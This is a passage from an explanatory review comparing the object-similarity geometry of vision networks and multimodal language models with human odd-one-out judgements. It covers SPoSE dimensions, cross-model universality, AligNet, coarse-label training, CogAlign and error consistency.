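Some network dimensions have a human counterpart. The best-matching pair correlated at 0.80 across objects, which leaves about a third of the variance unshared, and other pairs matched less well. The overall resemblance between the two geometries was spread across many dimensions. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the comparison with human similarities.

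Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the network's dimensions encode what their highest-scoring pictures suggest. They mapped which parts of a picture drove each dimension, generated pictures that scored high on a dimension, and edited properties such as colour, shape and background in existing pictures. The dimensions mostly responded as expected from their labels.

Yet these tests made the network look more human-like than the direct comparison did. A dimension can score pictures of animals highest, respond to the animal in each of those pictures, and still give low scores to many other animals that people would group with them. Tests that start from a dimension's highest-scoring pictures are unlikely to reveal these low scores.

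### One triplet, two reasons

An invented example with two dimensions shows how a network and a person can make the same choice for different reasons. In the table, the human embedding gives most weight to whether something is food, and the network's gives most weight to whether it is red.

| Object | Human: food | Human: red | Network: food | Network: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
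| Cherry | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banana | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the triplet of strawberry, cherry and hammer, the similarity of the two fruits is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 in both embeddings, and the other two similarities are zero. At a temperature of 1, the softmax rule gives the hammer a probability of 0.86 in both, so the choices match.

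Deleting one dimension at a time and recomputing the probability shows which dimension is responsible. Without the food dimension, the human probability for the hammer falls to 0.39, barely above chance, but without the red dimension it falls only to 0.83. The network shows the reverse pattern, with the probability falling to 0.39 without red and 0.83 without food.

Mahner and colleagues applied this deletion test to real triplets on which VGG-16 and people gave the same answer. For some triplets, the network's answer depended on different dimensions from the human one. The human choices depended mainly on semantic dimensions, while visual dimensions played a larger part in the network's choices.

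The difference affects choices when meaning and appearance favour different answers. For strawberry, banana and fire engine, the human embedding gives the fire engine a probability of 0.81 of being the odd one out, while the network gives the banana 0.81. Some random triplets are like this, but meaning and appearance often coincide. Most animals, for example, have fur, feathers or scales and no straight edges. Odd-one-out accuracy counts every choice that matches the human one as a success, whether it was based on meaning or appearance.

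Two representations can have different dimensions but the same distances, because a rotation changes the dimensions without changing the dot products. A list of dimensions is therefore more useful for explaining why two geometries differ than for showing that they do.

### Dimensions that many networks share

If a network's visual dimensions are peculiar to that network, comparing it with many others should reveal this. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models, using 12 photographs of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. This time they didn't sample any choices. They started from the distance d between two photographs in a network's second-to-last layer and turned it into a similarity,

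$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical activity and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The value σ determines how quickly it falls. They then looked for a table W, with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers, that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert S-WW^\top\rVert^2$$

Each column is a dimension, and the similarity of two photographs is approximately the sum of 50 products, as in SPoSE.

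Because every network processed the same photographs, the columns can be compared directly. For each pair of networks, Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, one to one, so that the total agreement was as high as possible. The agreement s between two matched dimensions is their squared cosine similarity. Non-negative dimensions always overlap somewhat by chance, so the researchers shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, a, as a threshold. The corrected agreement is

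$$\frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

with negative values set to zero. An agreement of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, for example, becomes 0.33. A dimension's universality is its average corrected agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 networks.

Universality ranged from nearly zero to 0.54. When the researchers fitted the same network's similarities twice, the median agreement was only 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about two thirds of the practical maximum. Most networks had both widely shared dimensions and ones of their own. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the shared dimensions come from training.

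Raters then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions. Among the least universal dimensions, 78% had no meaning or visual property that most raters could identify. Among the most universal, 4% had none, and 80% were semantic or a mix of semantic and visual. The most universal dimensions mainly separated kinds of object, while the least universal mainly varied among photographs of the same kind of object.

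In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) had already examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks of varied design and found dimensions that the networks share. Some of these encode simple image statistics and others encode meaning. The newer study also measures how a dimension's content changes with its universality, the degree to which different networks share it.

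### Universality, human choices and monkey recordings

The universal dimensions are also more human-like. Mahner and colleagues computed each network's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from its extracted dimensions, without fitting anything to the human choices. Across the 162 networks, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with average universality. When they split each network's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal, the universal half predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, where chance is 33%.

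A second test used electrode recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. This late stage of object vision matched human judgements best in Mur and colleagues' work. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (a correlation of 0.74), and the more universal half of the dimensions again did better than the other half. The monkeys never judged triplets, so this result can't come from something peculiar to the odd-one-out task.

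However, the less universal dimensions matter just as much to a network's own distances. Mahner and colleagues deleted each dimension in turn and measured how much less accurately the rest reproduced the network's similarities. This loss had almost no correlation (0.01) with how universal the deleted dimension was. A network's geometry therefore depends heavily on dimensions that few other networks share, that people mostly can't interpret and that do little to predict human choices. Training has to shrink or replace these dimensions to make the whole geometry human-like.

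It is less clear why networks converge on the universal dimensions. Universality had no reliable relationship with ImageNet accuracy or the number of parameters, and networks of different architectures trained on the same ImageNet labels didn't differ significantly. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to rule out substantial effects. For example, self-supervised networks that learned by contrasting or clustering images were far more universal than those trained on puzzles such as detecting rotation. That comparison included only ten networks, and the difference just missed significance after correction.

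The training task did matter in one larger comparison, which included ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks. Those that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, although all of the networks scored low.

The universality measure matches dimensions one to one, so a network that divides "animal" into "mammal" and "bird" scores lower even if its distances hardly change. The ranking of networks by universality also correlates at 0.89 with a ranking by CKA, which compares whole tables of similarities. For a whole network, universality therefore largely measures how much its geometry resembles that of other networks. The study is more distinctive in showing which dimensions account for the resemblance.

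### Nine AligNet models against their originals

The correlations across networks don't show whether making a network more human-like makes it more universal, so Mahner and colleagues compared nine AligNet models with the original versions of the same networks.

| Measure | Original | AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average universality | 0.203 | 0.258 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| Correlation with monkey recordings | 0.352 | 0.404 |

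The accuracies come from the 50 extracted dimensions, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores in the AligNet study. Universality rose in eight of the nine networks. The average increase was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.100.

The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because AligNet's teacher was fitted to THINGS choices. The other two measures involve no human choices. Universality rose, which suggests that the training moved the networks towards dimensions that vision models often learn anyway. It might have fallen if AligNet had raised accuracy by adding dimensions that people have and other vision models lack. The rise supports the earlier evidence that training on human judgements mostly changes the emphasis on properties that strong networks already encode.

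The improvement on the monkey recordings is evidence that the change extends beyond the odd-one-out task. But the recordings were predicted through a fitted linear map, so the improvement doesn't show that the distances between pictures moved closer to those in monkey cortex. The correlation of 0.404 is also only about half the noise ceiling, whose median was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other.

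The comparison doesn't include students trained to copy the original SigLIP teacher, before it was fitted to human judgements. Those students' distances also became more human-like, and copying a strong vision model like SigLIP might raise universality too. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole AligNet procedure, and the share due to human judgements is unknown.

### Eight broad categories and no similarity judgements

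VGG-16 and many of the other networks learned to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories, including over a hundred dog breeds. Telling the breeds apart depends on coat, colour and shape, which may be one reason for the visual bias. Mehta and Bonner's coarsely trained networks, whose distances matched the SPoSE embedding so well, didn't have to make such distinctions, and their training included no similarity judgements.

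Mehta and Bonner made the coarse categories from the features of an existing network, such as CLIP. They found the direction along which the features of the ImageNet pictures varied most, and split the pictures at the median. In CLIP, this direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The next two directions gave two more splits, making eight classes. They then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to predict each picture's class.

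The advantage over training on 1,000 categories appeared in four quite different architectures. For each object, Mehta and Bonner correlated a network's similarities between that object and all the others with the human similarities. The eight-class network did better than the 1,000-category network for 82% of objects. A network trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 pictures also beat one trained on 1,000 categories with about a million pictures.

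Training on coarse labels changes how a network's features are organised, rather than simply discarding detail from the usual representation. When Mehta and Bonner reduced a 1,000-category network to its strongest few directions, it still matched human similarity judgements less well than a coarsely trained network reduced to the same number of directions.

But the choice of classes matters. Classes based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, produced networks that matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network. Eight hand-defined classes worked much better. They combined three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. The resulting network matched human similarity judgements better than one trained on 1,000 categories, but slightly less well than one trained on the CLIP classes.

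So a network can develop a broadly human-like geometry without behavioural fitting, but these networks still learned from human information. People wrote the captions that CLIP learned from, and Mehta and Bonner picked the three handmade distinctions because those distinctions are known to organise human visual cortex. An eight-class label carries at most three bits per picture, but people's ideas about which differences matter helped determine what those bits encode.

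Mehta and Bonner's comparison also includes no networks fitted to human choices, such as gLocal or AligNet versions, which would best show what fitting adds. The object-by-object analysis is still affected by SPoSE's emphasis on broad categories, because most of the objects it compares with a gorilla, for example, are not animals.

Comparisons within categories would be a better test of whether coarse labels can replace human judgements. Eight-class training doesn't directly train a network to separate pictures within a class, but the human choices in AligNet didn't add much to that separation either. If an eight-class network matched AligNet on both the coarse and the fine triplets in Levels, there would be little reason to collect millions of odd-one-out judgements for training.

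## Multimodal language models that answer in words

The networks described so far turn each picture into a vector, and researchers work out a network's choice from the distances between vectors. A multimodal language model takes pictures and text as input and writes its choice, such as the letter B. Training it on human choices changes what it writes but can leave the distances between its vectors for the pictures unchanged.

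In a typical design, a vision encoder turns each picture into a set of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the question. The language model ends with a hidden vector h and gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) the probability

$$p(w)=\frac{\exp(h\cdot u_w)}{\sum_v \exp(h\cdot u_v)}$$

where u_w is a learned vector for token w. If the person picked B, training minimises −log p(B), which contains no distance between pictures. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, confirmed that in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, changing one picture doesn't affect the encoder's vectors for another, so the comparison has to happen in the language model. AligNet could correct a wrong pick only by moving the pictures' final vectors. In a language model, training can instead change how later layers compare the pictures, or how they turn the comparison into a letter. This is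 the freedom of the matrix G again, with a far more flexible decoder after the hidden layer.

### A geometry inferred from answers

Researchers can still fit a human-style embedding to a language model's choices. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave 4.7 million THINGS triplets to two models that are now old. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process pictures, so it received the objects' names and short descriptions. They then fitted SPoSE to each model's answers.

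| Measure | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the embedding on held-out choices from the same source | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured similarities, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Two dimensions count as a match if their correlation is above 0.4, so they may share as little as 16% of their variance. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions because the human embedding has 66, so the equal number isn't a finding. Both models lacked dimensions for specific colours, such as "red" and "black", and split some human dimensions into narrower ones, such as vegetables within food. A larger share of their dimensions was semantic than in the human embedding, whereas VGG-16 was biased towards visual dimensions.

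All of this geometry comes from the models' outputs. Du and colleagues chose the method partly because companies don't release the internal features of models like ChatGPT. For two open models, they also compared the similarities implied by each model's choices with cosine similarities between its internal features. The table gives the correlations for the same 48 objects.

| Model | Choices and features | Choices and people | Features and people |
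|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Qwen2-VL's choices imply a much more human-like geometry than its visual features have. The correlation between choices and features is only 0.38, and it falls to about 0.13 when the human similarities are held constant, so most of what they share is also shared with people. Du and colleagues conclude that embeddings fitted to choices are a feasible way to study closed models. That is reasonable for studying behaviour, but the weak correlation makes choices a poor substitute for the features.

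However, the Qwen2-VL features came from the last layer of its vision encoder, before the language model had processed them. Distances in some later layer may be much closer to those implied by the choices. The brain comparison in the same study doesn't settle this, because Du and colleagues used CLIP's features to predict each photograph's values on the 66 dimensions, then compared those predictions with fMRI.

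The models' choices may also depend more on words than on pictures. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that these models do better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when their internal features contain enough information about both. Every THINGS object has a name, so a model could name the three objects and compare the words. ChatGPT-3.5, which was given no pictures, still produced 31 dimensions that match human ones.

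In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) inferred a geometry from ratings instead of choices. They asked several models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9, then arranged the rocks in eight dimensions so that the order of the distances matched the ratings. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red–green hue. Spaces derived from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's rock classifications better than a space derived from human ratings did, perhaps because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

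Sanders and colleagues call this the models' "internal geometry", but they too recovered it from written answers. They also let each axis stretch separately before comparing the spaces. This is a sensible way to find shared dimensions, but it changes distances, so a good match afterwards doesn't mean the original distances agree.

### CogAlign: training on written reasons

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained multimodal models to give a reason as well as a choice. Their method, CogAlign, starts from the 66 human SPoSE dimensions. For each triplet, it applies the deletion test that Mahner and colleagues used on VGG-16 and treats the dimension with the largest effect as the reason for the human choice. In the earlier example with a strawberry, a cherry and a hammer, that dimension would be food.

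A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then writes up to 200 words about the three objects from the point of view of that dimension. E and colleagues add descriptions of the objects before this text and the human choice after it. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 80,000 such examples, mixed with about 229,000 general ones to limit forgetting. For the odd-one-out examples, training minimises

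$$-\sum_t \log P(w_t\mid \text{pictures, question, earlier tokens})$$

where the tokens w_t make up the reason and then the answer. Each token counts equally, so most of the loss concerns the wording of the reason. Choosing the right object affects only a few tokens at the end.

The written reasons are often poor. In one published example, the objects are a corset, bacon and a piggy bank, the human choice is the corset, and the selected dimension is "food-related". The reason given is that bacon is food and the other two have little to do with food. This supports choosing the bacon, but the text names the corset as the odd one out. Such mismatches are unsurprising because the prompt for writing the reason doesn't include the human choice. E and colleagues used another model, Kimi K3, to grade a sample of the reasons. It rated 93% as based on the assigned dimension but only 70% as logically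 valid.

The deletion step can also pick a misleading dimension. It uses the absolute change in probability, so it could select a dimension that made the human choice less likely. And it keeps only one dimension, even when several contributed about equally.

### More human choices from the same encoder

E and colleagues tested the models on 453,642 held-out triplets. The untrained models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step in writing first.

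| Qwen3-VL model | Untrained, immediate answer | Untrained, step by step | CogAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Writing out its reasoning raised the untrained 30B model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, taking it from about 11% to 62% of the way between chance and the ceiling of 68.7%. The model's choices improved this much even though its weights and the vision encoder's distances between pictures stayed the same.

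CogAlign added another 3.4 points for the 4B model, 4.7 for the 8B and 0.8 for the 30B. The test triplets were new combinations of objects the models had seen in training. Each of the 1,854 objects appeared about 129 times on average in the 80,000 training triplets, so the models could have learned facts about particular objects. This makes the test easier than Muttenthaler and colleagues' linear probing test, in which CLIP with a fitted map reached 60.6% on objects left out of the fitting.

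To test whether the reasons matter, E and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on choices alone. It scored 56.2%, compared with 56.6% for the untrained model reasoning step by step and 59.3% after training with reasons. If the choice-only model answered immediately, as its training would encourage, it would be fairer to compare it with the untrained model answering immediately, but E and colleagues don't report that score for Qwen2.5-VL. Training on choices alone may have helped a great deal by that comparison. For Qwen3-VL-4B, training on generic reasons gave 47.6% and training on just the name of the dimension gave 42.8%, both well below the untrained model's step-by-step score.

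Telling the untrained 4B model which dimension to consider didn't help either. Accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, partly because the model sometimes listed irrelevant properties until it ran out of space.

E and colleagues also measured what they call behavioural representational geometry. For 48 objects, they counted how often a model kept each pair together and correlated these counts with human counts. The correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.82 to 0.85 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Both before and after training, Qwen2.5-VL was about three points more accurate than Qwen3-VL on THINGS triplets, yet its choices implied a less human-like geometry. As in Du and colleagues' work, these similarities come from the models' answers, so the rise doesn't show that distances inside the models changed.

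The effects on other tasks were mixed. Scores on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects, rose by three to four points in all three Qwen3-VL models. On MMBench, a broad test of visual skills, they fell by 1.6 points for the 4B model, 0.1 for the 8B and 3.6 for the 30B. E and colleagues call the loss slight, but some skills changed much more. The 4B model's accuracy fell from 67% to 49% on spatial relationships and rose from 67% to 75% on reasoning about physical properties. The human judgements may not have caused either change, since the researchers didn't test a model trained only on the general examples.

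### A brain map without the losses

One test in the CogAlign study does look at internal distances. E and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B one photograph at a time with the instruction to describe it, and recorded the hidden activity at the end of the picture. They computed the distances between photographs before and after training and compared them with fMRI recordings from four people. For each small sphere of brain tissue c, the change in the RSA correlation is

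$$\Delta(c)=\text{RSA}_{\text{after}}(c)-\text{RSA}_{\text{before}}(c)$$

Before drawing the map, they replaced every negative change with 0.00000001, so the map can't show where the model became less similar to the brain. If the correlation rises by 0.03 in one place and falls by 0.03 in another, the average change is zero, but the replacement raises it to 0.015. Even random fluctuations around zero would produce a map that shows only improvements.

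E and colleagues justify this by describing the negative changes as extremely close to zero and due to computational noise. They don't report the number or size of these changes, or the average change with them included. They report a significant improvement in all four people (p < 0.001), but they give no effect size and don't specify whether the test used the altered values. Real losses would not be surprising, because Chong and colleagues found that moving a brain model towards similarity judgements made its predictions of brain activity worse.

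The positive changes were in late visual areas that respond to bodies, faces and places, among others, and they appeared whichever of the last few layers the researchers used. This is some evidence that training changed the internal geometry consistently. But the change could come from the general training examples, because the brain comparison has no control model trained without the human judgements. It also doesn't test whether distances inside the model match human similarity judgements. A more direct test would measure distances between THINGS pictures in the same layer before and after training, and correlate both sets with human similarity judgements.

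### Making the same mistakes as people

*More Accurate, Less Human* found that accuracy can also hide differences in behaviour itself. It tested 45 models, made up of 15 vision encoders, seven open multimodal models and 23 closed ones. The four grouping tasks were recognising silhouettes, finding the odd colour among three, counting the colours in a scatterplot, and picking the odd object in THINGS triplets.

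For silhouettes, the study also measured error consistency, the extent to which a model and people get the same pictures wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the fraction of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is what that fraction would be if their errors were independent. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the pictures. If 15 of the 20 pictures each gets wrong are the same, they agree on 90%, and κ is 0.69. If they share only four errors, they agree on 68% and κ is zero, although each is still 80% accurate.

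The ten human observers averaged 71.9% accuracy, with a mean κ of 0.489 between pairs of people. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Type | Silhouette accuracy | Silhouette error consistency | Object odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Encoder | 83.8% | 0.365 | 45.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Encoder | 75.0% | 0.453 | 49.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Open | 70.0% | 0.452 | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | 82.3% | 0.391 | 31.7% |
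| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 77.5% | 0.589 | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 76.2% | 0.510 | 56.2% |

Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 fell short of this level, but that count overstates the gap because the average agreement between two people is a demanding standard. There were only 80 test pictures, so each value of κ is uncertain, and people varied widely. The least typical person had a κ of 0.313 with the other nine, and 31 of the 34 models exceeded that. Many of these models make somewhat different errors from the average person but are still within the human range.

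Nor did human-like performance on one task reliably predict it on another. The rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but on object triplets it barely beat the 39% that a model would get by always answering "1". (People happened to choose the first object in 39% of these triplets.)

### Structure that doesn't reach the answer

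None of the seven open multimodal models beat that 39% on object triplets. They scored 32% to 39%, and several of the smaller ones gave the same position nearly every time. The four encoders trained on images and captions scored 43% to 50% using the distances between their picture vectors. Multimodal models use similar encoders, so their picture vectors probably contain structure that the models don't use when they answer. Here the geometry is more human-like than the behaviour, the reverse of Du and colleagues' result for Qwen2-VL.

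The comparison isn't exact, because the encoders processed three separate pictures while the multimodal models were given them numbered in a single image. The study also tested relatives of the models' encoders, not the encoders themselves. Still, LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and its error consistency on silhouettes (0.452), where it only has to name one thing, is almost the same as CLIP's (0.453). This suggests that the problem lies in comparing three objects to find the odd one.

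The wording of the question also matters. Qwen2-VL-7B did no better than guessing here, but when Du and colleagues tested the same model, the similarities implied by its choices correlated at 0.70 with human ones, which couldn't happen if it were always guessing. The open models in *More Accurate, Less Human* had at most 40 tokens to answer a prompt that asked for a number, while the closed models had room to reason if they were designed to. Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen3-VL so much that this difference may explain part of the gap between open and closed models.

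Zhang's experiments give more direct evidence that information gets lost inside the language model. In one task, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the exact copy of a marked squiggle among four candidates in a second picture. It was right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple classifier reached 64% using the model's hidden activity at the point where the model answers. But removing the activity the classifier relied on changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model wasn't using it.

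Zhang found a different failure when the model had to match corresponding parts of two different objects of the same kind. The language model's vectors for the pictures contained the information, but it didn't reach the point where the model answers. Training a few attention heads, which carry information from one part of the input to another, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. This changed only 0.02% of the parameters and left the vision encoder unchanged. Better use of existing picture vectors can therefore raise accuracy substantially.

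Models may also often fail to use visual evidence they have encoded when they answer ordinary questions about pictures. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied questions about properties such as an object's colour, material or shape. They estimate that in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, the model had encoded the necessary visual evidence but failed to use it.

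Researchers can't make the same check on the closed models because they have no access to the hidden layers and could test only the models' answers. Ten of the 23 beat every encoder on object triplets, led by GPT-5.5 at 56.2%. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether those models place pictures at more human-like distances than CLIP does or compare the pictures more effectively after encoding them.
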